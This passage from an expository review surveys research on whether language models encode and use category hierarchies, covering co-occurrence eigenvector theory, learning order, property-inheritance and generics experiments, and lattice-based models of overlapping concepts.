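If w is the similarity within a branch and x the similarity across branches, the broad split has an eigenvalue of 1 + w − 2x and each fine split has an eigenvalue of 1 − w. The difference is 2(w − x), so the broad split has the larger eigenvalue exactly when animals in the same branch are more similar than animals in different branches.

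Eigenvalues measure how much of the variation among the vectors lies along each direction. When there are too few dimensions, the best fit keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues. With two dimensions, it would keep those with eigenvalues 2.0 and 1.2, and the dog and the wolf would have identical vectors. With four, the fit is exact. The same similarities result if each animal's vector is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one for "animal" (squared length 0.2), one for "canine" or "fish" (0.4), and one for the species (0.4). Co-occurrence can thus produce the kind of arrangement that Park and colleagues derived from how a category vector should behave.

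### The theorem

Nava and Wyart prove a general version for perfect binary trees, in which every category has exactly two children and all the lowest words are at the same depth. Category names also count as words, so "canine" has its own vector. For such a tree, the eigenvectors of M can be chosen so that each one either gives the same weight to all words at the same level, or contrasts the two halves below a single category and gives zero weight to every other word.

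The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is of the level-by-level kind and has only positive weights. Among the contrasts, the leading eigenvalue for a category higher in the tree is at least as large as that for a category lower down. The main directions therefore separate broad branches before finer ones.

The proof uses the tree's symmetry. Swapping the two halves below "canine" changes no distances in the tree. A word outside the canines is equally far from matching words in the two halves, so their opposite weights cancel at that word, and the contrast stays within the canine part of the tree. M therefore splits into independent blocks, one for each category. The block for a shorter subtree forms a corner of the block for a taller one. Because the blocks are symmetric matrices, the taller subtree's largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the shorter one's.

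An appendix extends the result to trees with any fixed number of children. The exact argument fails when sibling branches differ in size or shape, as they do in real taxonomies. Nava and Wyart treat WordNet as a departure from the ideal case and rely on experiments to show that the departure is small enough.

### Tests on word2vec and language models

Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma and have a reasonably clear sense, and allowed each noun only one parent. From the resulting tree they sampled perfect binary trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each root word. They then compared the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of the words' dot products with the predicted ones. The score has a maximum of 1, reached when the top k predicted and actual directions overlap perfectly. Random directions would score k/15 on average.

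The word2vec vectors scored well above a baseline that shuffled vectors across the whole vocabulary. They also beat a stricter baseline that shuffled vectors only within each tree, which keeps the same 15 words but changes their positions. The stricter baseline is close to the control missing from Park and colleagues' study, although it also moves general words to specific positions and vice versa. Only 21 root words had enough descendants for a 15-word tree, but 144 had enough for a seven-word tree, and most of those smaller trees also beat the stricter baseline.

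The word2vec test is less independent than it sounds, because the researchers computed the vectors directly from M, without training a network, and had fitted the predicted curve to the same Wikipedia counts. The result does show that the average trend holds despite the variation between individual pairs, which was not guaranteed.

Gemma 2B is a better test, since Google trained it to predict the next token on 3 trillion tokens of text. Its output vectors also matched the predictions much more closely than either baseline, with or without whitening. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, though still above the baselines. The researchers tested one middle layer per model, using isolated words such as "Cat", so other layers or full sentences might show a stronger match.

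### Why larger eigenvalues come first in training

The theorem describes vectors after training, and an older result explains why a network should also learn broad distinctions before finer ones. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analysed a network that receives an item, such as a canary or an oak, and has to produce its properties, such as "can move". The network multiplies the input by one weight matrix and then by a second, with no nonlinearity, such as a ReLU, between them.

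The training data break down into modes, each of which pairs a distinction between items with the properties that go with it. A number s, the singular value, measures how much of the data a mode explains. If a is the strength with which the network has learned the mode so far, then

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the unit of time. The factor a on the right appears because the network multiplies two layers together, so weak weights in one layer slow down learning in the other. From a small start, a grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, and the time to learn the mode is roughly proportional to 1/s. In a network with a single weight matrix, the factor a is missing and all modes reach half their final strength at about the same time.

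Fitting vectors to M in small steps leads to the same equation, up to the unit of time, with eigenvalues in place of s. Starting from a strength of 0.001, the four-animal example gives these times:

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all four | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Canines against fish | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Within each branch | 0.4 | 7.5 |

At time 5, the distinction between canines and fish has reached 99% of its final strength, but the distinction between dogs and wolves has reached only 12%, so the model would treat dogs and wolves as nearly the same animal.

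This gap produces temporary errors. In one example from Saxe and colleagues, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises early in training and later falls. Early on, the network has learned to separate animals from plants, but not birds from fish. Because one of the two animals in its training data flies, the network extends that property to the whole category, even though the data contain no examples of salmon flying.

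Broader categories don't always have larger eigenvalues. If canines and fish occurred together less often than chance, with a similarity of −0.2, the eigenvalues of the common direction and the canine–fish split would swap. Saxe and colleagues show more generally that negative similarity between the categories at one level favours that level over the ones above it. They also found that the network doesn't learn a category if it covers too few items and properties to stand out from the noise. With 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items sharing 40 properties would be large enough to learn at a moderate noise level.

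### What later experiments confirmed

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extended the argument to models that predict the next word. Their matrix records which words can follow which contexts, and its largest singular values again correspond to what the model learns first. They trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…". By the 20th pass through the data, the model distinguished animals from plants. It distinguished finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes.

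The proof applies to a narrower setting than the experiment. Zhao and Thrampoulidis replaced the usual training objective with squared error, gave every context a freely adjustable vector, and assumed at least as many dimensions as words, whereas Gemma has about 125 times as many tokens as dimensions. They also showed that frequency can affect which classes a model separates first. When two classes appeared in many contexts and two others in only one, a model separated the common classes first, although no class was more general than the others.

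*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a larger artificial example, a transformer trained on an invented grammar with three levels of word categories. The broadest categories were visible in the word vectors by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000.

Results for natural language are harder to interpret. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) found that abstract grammatical patterns emerged in the same order in every training run, starting with whether a verb takes an object, but left open how much of this order is due to frequency. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) found that sparse autoencoder latents tended to respond to particular tokens early in training and to more abstract concepts later, which suggests the reverse of coarse-to-fine learning. The conflict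 may be smaller than it looks, because a model receives each token's identity as input but has to learn which tokens belong together.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on WordNet categories in a language model. The researchers trained probes for 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals, on the output vectors of Pythia-160M, a small model with public snapshots from throughout its training. Median accuracy, averaged over members and non-members, rose from 0.50 before training to 0.87 at the end. All 35 categories passed the researchers' threshold by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Keeping forms of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog", together in either the training set or the test set lowered the final figure only to 0.84, so repeated forms explain little of the result.

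Broad categories therefore appear early, but the study included no finer categories to compare them with. The study also found that by training step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a probe on the final activations could distinguish singular from plural subjects, while the model's choice between verb forms was still at chance. A category may likewise be present in the activations before the output vectors reflect it, so dates based on the output vectors may be too late.

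### How much of this applies to large transformers

The theory applies best to output vectors because each token has only one, as in word2vec. The middle layers compute a new representation for every context, and their match with the theory was weak. The theory also does not cover ambiguous words, whose meaning depends on the sentence. These studies did not test whether a large language model learns "animal" before "mammal" and "mammal" before "canine".

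The tests also don't show that the taxonomy stands out in a model's whole vocabulary. Nava and Wyart used WordNet to choose the words for each tree before computing the eigenvectors. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed 1,000-word samples from children's stories and Wikipedia without choosing words by category, individual directions often had no clear meaning. Combining the signs of the top five to seven directions gave recognisable groups, but these were mostly grammatical, such as past-tense verbs, or narrow, such as months. An auditor who looked only at the strongest directions would probably find grammatical groups before taxonomic ones such as animals.

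Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchy in the output vectors need not come from a special mechanism for handling categories, and their results support this, since word counts alone reproduce the pattern. Co-occurrence is therefore sufficient to produce the hierarchy, but it may not be the cause in Gemma. Testing that would require changing which words occur together in the training text, retraining the model and checking whether the geometry changes to match. Whether later computation relies on the pattern is a separate question. Sakata and colleagues' interventions suggest that some models do use category directions in their inner layers.

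### Association and membership

Nothing in M distinguishes being a kind of something from being mentioned alongside it. Suppose people often write about dogs and goldfish together as pets, and about wolves and sharks together as predators. Let the similarity be 0.6 for pairs that share a role, 0.4 for pairs of the same biological kind, and 0.2 for other pairs. The contrast between canines and fish now has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.6, while the contrast between pets and predators has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.0. By the same mathematics as before, pets against predators becomes the main split and the first one training produces.

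Nava and Wyart's experiments had little chance of detecting this, because they compared WordNet trees with shuffled versions of the same trees, not with groupings by topic. They also gave every word a single parent, so "dog" could not fall under both "canine" and "domestic animal". They found that close relatives in WordNet tend to occur together, but this does not imply that words that occur together are close relatives. "Dog" and "leash" presumably occur together far more often than by chance, though neither is a kind of the other.

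The same applies to words for people. If newspapers mention a nationality mainly in crime reports, its name will have a high similarity to words for criminals, even though most people of that nationality have committed no crime. Language models get more information than word2vec because they receive whole sentences in order. The phrase "dogs and other canines" indicates membership, for example, whereas "a dog on a leash" does not. A large model could use such phrases to distinguish membership from association, but a theory based on pairs of words cannot predict how well it does so.

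## Do models pass properties down from a category to its members?

If all canines have a certain hormone, then dogs have it. If we know only that dogs have it, wolves may well have it too, but this is a guess from one member of a category to another, which psychologists call induction. We would not expect a model to make either inference if its categories had no influence on its answers, so both inferences help test the claim that models use their hierarchies.

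Real properties are poor tests of inheritance. A model that attributes fur to dogs may have inferred this from mammals having fur, or it may have learned it directly from thousands of mentions of furry dogs in its training data. Researchers therefore invent properties that cannot have appeared in that data.

### Stored taxonomy or similarity

A model could pass a property down from birds to robins in two ways. It could store the fact that robins are birds and apply it, or it could compare the two concepts and pass the property on if they are similar enough. Using similarity would give the right answer most of the time, because members of a category usually resemble each other.

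*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) starts from a 1998 finding about people by the psychologist Steven Sloman. His participants were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that penguins are birds. Sloman concluded that people might be comparing categories instead of consulting a stored hierarchy.

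To tell the two mechanisms apart, an experiment needs cases in which they predict different answers. Suppose a model learns that fish have some new property, and we ask what else has it:

| | Stored taxonomy predicts | Similarity predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Trout | yes | yes |
| Seahorse | yes | no |
| Dolphin | no | yes |
| Chair | no | no |

Only the seahorse and the dolphin tell us anything. A model could score perfectly on trout and chairs without storing any taxonomy at all.

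### Are robins daxable?

Rodriguez and colleagues built a set of such cases from a catalogue of everyday objects, with 2,016 true pairs, such as bird and robin, and as many false ones. Half of the false pairs were as similar as possible and half as dissimilar as possible. For each pair, they asked a model a question such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

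One measure of similarity was based on how people use the words in text, and the other on people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. On the second measure, a bee is more similar to the category "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

The four models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave the answer the taxonomy implies in 84% to 90% of cases when false pairs were chosen by the text-based measure, and in 79% to 85% with the human-based measure. Guessing would give 50%. The models also mostly answered "No" when the question switched to a different invented property, so they were not responding to the two nouns alone.

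Similarity also affected the models' answers. On average, they leaned towards "Yes" for both similar and dissimilar members of a category, but more strongly for similar ones. They usually leaned towards "No" for non-members, but less strongly when those were similar to the category. The exception was Llama 3, which leaned towards "Yes" for similar non-members under the human-based measure.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that similarity correlates with the probability of "Yes" (0.59 to 0.68 for the human-based measure). These correlations are harder to interpret because they pool members and non-members. Members tend to be more similar to their category than non-members are, so even a model that relied only on taxonomy would show a positive correlation. The separate comparisons among members and among non-members are better evidence that both taxonomy and similarity matter.

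Inheritance should also work in only one direction. If robins are daxable, it doesn't follow that birds are. When the researchers swapped the nouns in true pairs, Gemma 2 9B changed its answer from "Yes" to "No" in 49% of cases, and the smaller Gemma did so in only 24%. A different prompt raised the smaller model's figure to 55%. Answering "Yes" both ways is not always a mistake, since other birds may well share a property that robins have. But a model that does so may be reacting to how closely the two nouns are related rather than to which one is the category.

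### Copying a relation between prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues intervened on the activations to find out what produces these answers. They looked for a subspace, a small set of directions, that records whether the second noun is a kind of the first. If there is one, copying the activations in it from one prompt to another should transfer the answer too.

Take a base prompt about birds and chairs, to which the model answers "No", and a source prompt about birds and robins, to which it answers "Yes". The intervention replaces the activations of the base prompt with

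h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. Everything else about the base prompt stays as it was. If the subspace holds the relation, the model should now answer "Yes" about birds and chairs. The researchers trained the intervention to find a suitable subspace on 3,000 prompts and tested it on the rest.

The intervention worked best at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. It worked poorly at the first noun, as one would expect, because the model has not yet read the second noun to compare it with. To test whether training alone could produce success, the researchers also trained interventions to make the model prefer the irrelevant words "chart" and "view". These always did worse.

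They then tested the same interventions on hard pairs only, meaning dissimilar members and similar non-members. The results for the human-based measure were:

| | Model's own answers match the taxonomy | Intervention succeeds, all pairs | Intervention succeeds, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
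| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from the drop in the last column that taxonomy and similarity are entangled in the models. With the text-based measure, the drop was only 3 to 5 points.

However, the first two columns are almost the same, which suggests a simpler explanation for the drop. An intervention counts as a success if the model gives the answer that the taxonomy implies for the source pair. If the model wrongly applies properties of birds to bees, an intervention that copies its answer perfectly still counts as a failure. The low scores on hard pairs may therefore mostly reflect the model's mistakes. The subspace could hold an answer that the model computed by combining taxonomy and similarity, and taxonomy and similarity might still be separate in earlier layers.

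### A taxonomy that no text mentions

When a test uses real nouns such as "robin" and "bird", nobody knows exactly what the model has read about them. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Latent Taxonomies* by inventing the nouns as well as the properties. A typical training sentence was "bisder chubbles bragely", in which "bisder" is a thing and "chubbles bragely" is what it does.

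Eight invented things form the bottom of a tree. They form four pairs, the pairs form two groups of four, and one category covers all eight. Each of these seven categories has two properties that all its members share. Two things in the same pair therefore share six properties, things in the same group of four but different pairs share four, and things in different groups share two. No sentence mentions the categories, so a model can only learn the taxonomy from which properties the things share.

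One thing, such as bisder, has an additional "probe" property, which the training text never attributes to its partner, ruper. The six things outside this pair each have a "control" property of their own. The researchers then gave the model the start of a sentence about ruper and measured how likely it was to continue with each of these properties. Their main measure is

induction advantage = log p(probe | ruper) − average of log p(control | ruper)

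averaged over 12 sentence patterns, 10 of which were not in the training text. It is zero if the model spreads properties to ruper indiscriminately. A value of 0.69 would mean that bisder's property is about twice as likely as a typical control property, since the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69.

Sobotka and colleagues took public snapshots of Pythia and OLMo 2 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and continued their ordinary training for 10,000 steps. During the first 5,000 steps, 4 of the 32 text sequences in each batch contained the invented facts, which made up roughly 2% to 4% of the tokens. They repeated the experiment with three different sets of invented words.

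Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B were trained on text that gave bisder the probe property. At first, the probability of this fact rose together with the probabilities of the same property and the control properties for ruper. Then the three separated. The memorised fact became the most likely, and bisder's property became clearly more likely for ruper than the control properties were. This second gap disappeared when the researchers left the shared properties out of the training text. The gap also faded within a few hundred steps once the invented facts stopped appearing.

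The activations changed in the same way, becoming more similar for things that shared a narrower category. A clustering method recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it from Pythia 160M, which it could not do before the models were trained on the invented facts. The method always joins clusters in pairs, so the tree's shape was built in, but only one of the 315 ways to arrange eight things in such a tree is correct. This result fills part of the gap in Nava and Wyart's argument about co-occurrence, because here the researchers did change the training text, and the geometry changed to match.

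Larger models spread the property less selectively. At a fixed amount of invented text, the induction advantage was greatest in the smallest Pythia model, and greater in OLMo 2 1B than in the 7B version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise individual facts so quickly that they have little need to group things. Larger Pythia models did learn the stated facts faster, which supports this explanation. However, each model kept the learning rate of its original training run, so size may not have been the only difference between them. More training on ordinary text beforehand generally increased the advantage.

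The experiment doesn't distinguish between stored taxonomy and similarity. Bisder and ruper belong to the same category because they have the most properties in common, so both mechanisms predict the same result. Separating them would require an invented animal that belongs to a category but shares few of its other properties, as a seahorse does among fish. The experiment also tests only induction, because no sentence attributes a property to a whole category that the model could pass down to its members.

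A follow-up experiment comes closer to showing that the models use what they have learned. Sobotka and colleagues trained two models on the shared properties alone and introduced the probe and control properties only in the prompt. The models still extended the probe property to the right partner more readily than the control properties. Training had never linked the new properties to anything, so the models must have used the grouping they had learned. However, when the prompt repeatedly grouped the things differently, the models came to follow the prompt's grouping.

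### Birds fly, but penguins don't

The invented taxonomy has no exceptions, but most real categories do. Under default inheritance, a model that has learned that birds fly should infer that an unfamiliar bird probably flies, and drop that inference when told the bird is a penguin.

Sentences such as "Birds fly" are generics. They express a general rule without "all" or "most", and a few flightless birds don't make them false. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of inference from generics. In one pattern, the Penguin Principle, the premises are that birds fly, penguins don't, all penguins are birds and Tweety is a penguin, and the question is whether we can infer that Tweety doesn't fly. Each pattern had 20 examples with real words and 20 with invented ones, such as "zarpies".

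On the 15 least controversial patterns, which include the Penguin Principle, Claude 3 Opus answered 96.5% correctly and GPT-4 93.5%, while ten models scored below 60%. The models tended to give similar answers for real and invented words, so the high scores don't seem to come from remembering facts about penguins. But the prompt included every premise, so a model could get the Penguin Principle right by applying the sentence about penguins without working out why it should override the one about birds.

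Further questions suggested that many models miss the difference between a generic and a universal statement. Kirkpatrick and Sterken told the models that Chuck is a cat, for example, and varied both the general premise and the question. For this pattern, the average results across the 28 models imply the following:

| Premise | Question | Share of "yes" answers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
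| Cats are cute | Can we reasonably infer that Chuck is cute? | 80% | yes |
| Cats are cute | Does it deductively follow? | 75% | no |
| All cats are cute | Does it deductively follow? | 75% | yes |

Adding "all" made almost no difference on average. The models may have read "cats are cute" as a statement about every cat, or they may have ignored the word "deductively", and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. Many may also just have tended to answer "yes". In all three cases, a high score on the ordinary inference is poor evidence of whether the model allows for exceptions.

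Asking models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy. Among models that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by 11 points on average, partly because they began to treat exceptions as counterexamples to the rule. But all 28 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models trained to reason at length may behave differently.

*Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) tests inheritance more directly. Each of its roughly 95,000 questions starts with a generic statement and an invented subtype. For example, cats sleep in trees and a Wumox is a cat, so Wumoxes sleep in trees. The question then adds a piece of information, and the model has to judge whether it strengthens the conclusion, weakens it or makes no difference. Being told that leopards are cats and sleep in trees should strengthen the conclusion, while being told that cheetahs are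 cats and don't should weaken it. In a harder version, the Wumox is a kind of cheetah, so the exception applies to it directly.

None of the 12 models did well on all the question types. The best had an overall F1 score of about 0.64 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of right cases a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.) The models generally handled information that strengthened the conclusion better than exceptions that weakened it. This is worrying for inheritance because it suggests that they apply the rule more readily than they restrict it.

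The answer key may partly explain the low score. The dataset counts learning that koalas sleep in trees as strengthening the conclusion about Wumoxes, on the grounds that varied evidence makes an argument stronger. A model whose answers treat koalas as irrelevant to cats would score lower, though many readers might agree with those answers.

### When a rule is worth stating

A model's use of exceptions also depends on what it takes a generic to mean. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" sounds right although very few mosquitoes do, while "Canadians are right-handed" sounds wrong although most Canadians are. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, compared the judgements of 12 models with those of people. Their starting point was a formula that an earlier study had fitted to people's ratings of 64 generics about properties:

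A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

A is how acceptable the generic is, from −3 to 3. P is how common the property is within the category, from 0 to 100. C is how strongly the property points to that category rather than another, also from −3 to 3. When C is 0, a property that is rare in the category (P = 10) gives A = −1.4, meaning people reject the generic, and a common one (P = 90) gives A = 1.8. When C is 3, even the rare property gives A = 1.8. People accept the sentence about mosquitoes because an insect that carries malaria is very likely to be a mosquito.

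The models' ratings depended on these two factors in broadly the same way as people's, though less clearly, and depended most on whether the model judged the statement to be true. Abassy and colleagues also steered the activations of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they pushed the activations along the direction for how common a property is, a generic's rating rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. A random push of the same size moved the rating by about 0.1 at most. The ratings therefore respond to an internal estimate of how widely a property holds within a category, which a model would need to treat "birds fly" as a rule with exceptions.

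Accepting a generic statement about a category is different from applying it to every member, and confusing the two can do harm. If a model accepts "Mosquitoes carry malaria" because a few mosquitoes do, and then reads it as a statement about all of them, as many of Kirkpatrick and Sterken's models may have done, it would conclude that any given mosquito carries malaria. The same two steps produce a stereotype when the statement is about a group of people.

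### How far models use their categories

Rodriguez and colleagues provide the best evidence here that models use category membership rather than merely encode it. Sakata and colleagues changed a model's answer about a category by inserting that category's vector, but this might only have made the model more likely to output the category's name. In Rodriguez and colleagues' "daxable" experiment, the edit changes whether the model extends a new property from one noun to another, and the model never has to name a category.

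In at least some models, the edit also seems to capture more than a loose association. Rodriguez and colleagues repeated successful interventions with the two nouns reversed, so that the source prompt asked whether birds are daxable given that robins are. At the last token of the second noun, the edit then worked in only 7% to 8% of cases in Gemma 2 9B and 6% to 16% in Llama 3 8B. The order should not have mattered if the subspace encoded only that robins and birds are related. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the edit still worked in 71% to 77% of cases.

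These results make a reasonable case that some models with up to 9 billion parameters use information about which noun falls under which. This is weaker than showing that they use a hierarchy. Each question involves a single link, so the results don't show whether a model can follow a chain from animal to bird to robin, and the intervention cannot separate membership from similarity. None of these interventions tests exceptions. To do so, one could tell a model that birds are daxable but penguins are not, then copy the relation between penguin and an invented subtype into a question about an ordinary bird. If the model relies on the hierarchy as default inheritance requires, its answer should change from "Yes" to "No".

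## Are the concepts a tree, or do categories overlap?

Several of the experiments described so far could not have found overlapping categories, because they allowed each concept only one parent. But a dog is both a canine and a pet, and a person can belong to two sensitive categories at once. Formal concept analysis, which Rudolf Wille and his colleagues in Darmstadt developed in the 1980s, derives a hierarchy from a table of objects and attributes without assuming that the hierarchy is a tree.

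### Seven concepts from four animals

Take the four animals as objects and three columns of their original table, "canine", "fish" and "pet", as attributes. As before, the dog and the goldfish are the pets. Two operations connect the rows and columns of this table. For a set of animals A, A′ is the set of attributes that all of them share. For a set of attributes B, B′ is the set of animals that have all of them. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) for which

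A′ = B and B′ = A

For example, the dog and the goldfish share only the attribute "pet", and no other animal has it, so the two animals and "pet" form a concept. The wolf doesn't form a concept by itself, because the dog also has its only attribute, "canine". The closure of a set of animals is the set of all animals that have every attribute the original set shares, so the closure of the wolf alone contains both the wolf and the dog. A set of animals forms a concept with its shared attributes only if its closure adds no animals.

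The table yields seven concepts:

| Animals | Shared attributes | Directly below |
|---|---|---|
| all four | none | – |
| dog, wolf | canine | all four |
| goldfish, shark | fish | all four |
| dog, goldfish | pet | all four |
| dog | canine, pet | canine and pet |
| goldfish | fish, pet | fish and pet |
| no animal | canine, fish, pet | dog and goldfish |

The meet of two concepts is the most general concept below both of them. It contains the animals they have in common, so the meet of "canine" and "pet" contains only the dog. The join is the most specific concept above both. It contains every animal that has all the attributes they share. The join of the dog and the goldfish is "pet". "Canine" and "pet" share no attributes, so their join contains all four animals, including the shark, which is neither. An order in which every set of concepts has a meet and a join is a complete lattice.

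No tree can represent this lattice, because the concept containing only the dog has two parents and neither contains the other. Removing either link would lose the fact that the dog is a canine or the fact that it is a pet. The empty concept at the bottom also has two parents, but that is not evidence of overlap. Without the "pet" column, the lattice would be an ordinary tree with the empty concept added underneath. A model's concepts can therefore form a lattice even if no categories overlap, so only concepts that have members and more than one parent are evidence of overlap.

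The result also depends on the choice of attributes. Adding "wild" for the wolf and the shark would raise the number of concepts to ten and give each animal its own concept. Adding "has gills" would create no new concepts, because the animals with gills are exactly the fish. Inheritance is strict, because a concept has an attribute only if all its members do. If we added "has a bony skeleton", the concept "fish" would not have it, because the shark doesn't, and the lattice could not record that fish usually have bony skeletons.

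### Attributes as half-spaces

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that the geometry of language models contains such lattices. Each attribute m has a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m, and an object with representation v has the attribute if

v·d_m ≥ τ_m

The points that satisfy this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary, in a region called a half-space. A concept with several attributes corresponds to the region where the attributes' half-spaces overlap.

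Two dimensions are enough to represent the four animals. If the dog is at (1, 1), the wolf at (1, −1), the goldfish at (−1, 1) and the shark at (−1, −1), then "canine" is the right half of the plane, "fish" is the left half and "pet" is the upper half. Only the dog is in the upper right quarter, where "canine" and "pet" overlap. Directions can therefore represent overlapping categories as easily as they represent a tree.

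Xiong also shows that one can often remove the thresholds by shifting all the representations by the same amount, so that every boundary passes through the origin. This always works if the attribute directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

### Graded membership

Real attributes rarely separate objects perfectly, so Xiong replaces the yes-or-no condition with a degree between 0 and 1:

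P(v has m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(v·d_m − τ_m)))

An object at the threshold gets a value of 0.5, and α controls how quickly the value changes on either side. If α is 4, an object 0.5 above the threshold gets 0.88 and one 0.5 below gets 0.12. Building a lattice from these values requires a cut-off δ to turn them back into yes or no.

The choice of cut-off can determine whether categories overlap. Suppose the dog scores 0.95 for "pet", the goldfish 0.7, and the wolf and the shark close to 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, the result is the lattice of seven concepts. With a cut-off of 0.8, the goldfish is no longer a pet and only five concepts remain. The dog's only parent is now "canine", and the lattice is a tree apart from the empty concept. An auditor who reports overlapping categories therefore needs to show that the overlap persists across a reasonable range of cut-offs.

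It is also unclear what an intermediate value means. A score of 0.7 might mean that the model treats the goldfish as a less typical pet, or that the direction is a poor guide to whether goldfish are pets. Xiong's tests cannot separate these explanations because their labels are all yes or no. Comparing the scores with people's ratings of how typical different pets are would help.

### A theorem that applies to any table

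Xiong proves that thresholding the graded values gives a complete lattice for any objects, directions, thresholds and cut-off. Xiong points out in the appendix that, once the cut-off has produced a yes/no table, this follows from a standard result of formal concept analysis.

The theorem therefore isn't evidence that language models organise their concepts in a particular way. Any such table has a lattice, even one built from random points and directions or filled in by tossing coins. As with the "bleggs" and "rubes", the structure follows from the method of construction. Evidence for the hypothesis has to come from how well the table matches the real attributes of things, and how well the resulting order matches a real hierarchy.

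### Tests on five WordNet domains

Xiong tested both on animals, plants, food, events and cognition. WordNet provided the objects and the "is a" links but no attributes. Xiong therefore used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to generate a list of attributes for each domain, such as "can fly" and "lays eggs", and to label every object with the ones that applied.

Xiong represented each object by averaging the model's last-layer activations over the tokens of its name and over its synonyms. Xiong then used linear discriminant analysis to find a direction for each attribute, and set the threshold halfway between the average for training objects with the attribute and the average for those without it. Xiong first tested whether this rule correctly labeled objects outside the training set. The second test, subsumption, measured whether comparing two concepts' attributes could predict that one falls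 under the other in WordNet.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were as follows, with F1 scores in per cent:

| | Objects | Attributes | Attribute recovery | Subsumption | Subsumption: averaging baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
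| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Gemma 7B had the highest score for attribute recovery, 83.2% on both animals and plants. Random directions scored between 45% and 50%. Llama had the highest score for subsumption, 77.1% on animals.

The attribute scores are good evidence that one can decode many properties of things from the activations. But a direction for "lays eggs" may mostly detect insects and birds. Testing on whole branches absent from training, as Sakata and colleagues did, would show whether the direction captures the attribute itself.

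A probe can also score well on attributes and still produce a wrong lattice. Suppose it gets 11 of the 12 entries in the four-animal table right but labels the shark a pet. Every fish in the table is now labelled a pet, so the lattice gains a false "is a" link that places "fish" under "pet". The goldfish also no longer has a concept to itself. With 100 attributes there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, so errors in the table could produce many spurious concepts.

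The subsumption test is closer to the hypothesis, and a gain of about ten points over averaging is substantial. Xiong notes that the method predicts the hierarchy without access to the true one. It never receives the WordNet links, but GPT-4o presumably knows that dogs are canines, and its labels for dogs may reflect this. Xiong does not report how well GPT-4o's table predicts the hierarchy on its own. If the table did about as well, the result would mainly show that the model's activations contain the attributes, and the order among concepts would come from GPT-4o's labels.

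The difficulty of the test also depends on the false pairs, which Xiong does not describe. "A canine is a dog", which has the right two concepts in the wrong order, is harder to reject than "an oyster is a canine".

### What the inclusion score measures

To compare two concepts, Xiong gives each a profile π that lists its average projection onto every attribute direction, and rescales the profile to length one. The score for "A is a B" is

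Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

where both sums run over the attributes m. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts A's projection into a degree of membership, and φ(x) = log(1 + e^x) gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B. The score is therefore a weighted average of how far A has the attributes that matter for B.

For example, suppose there are two attributes, "howls or barks" and "lives with people". The profile of "canine" is (1, 0), and that of "dog" is (0.71, 0.71). The score is 0.67 for "a dog is a canine" and 0.62 for "a canine is a dog", so the formula correctly identifies "dog" as the child and "canine" as the parent.

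With 100 attributes, however, a profile of length one has entries of around 0.1. Since σ(0.1) is 0.525 and σ(−0.1) is 0.475, all scores end up close to 0.5. When the entries are this small, the formula for n attributes is approximately

½ + (0.17 S_A + 0.13 cos(A, B)) / (0.69n + 0.5 S_B)

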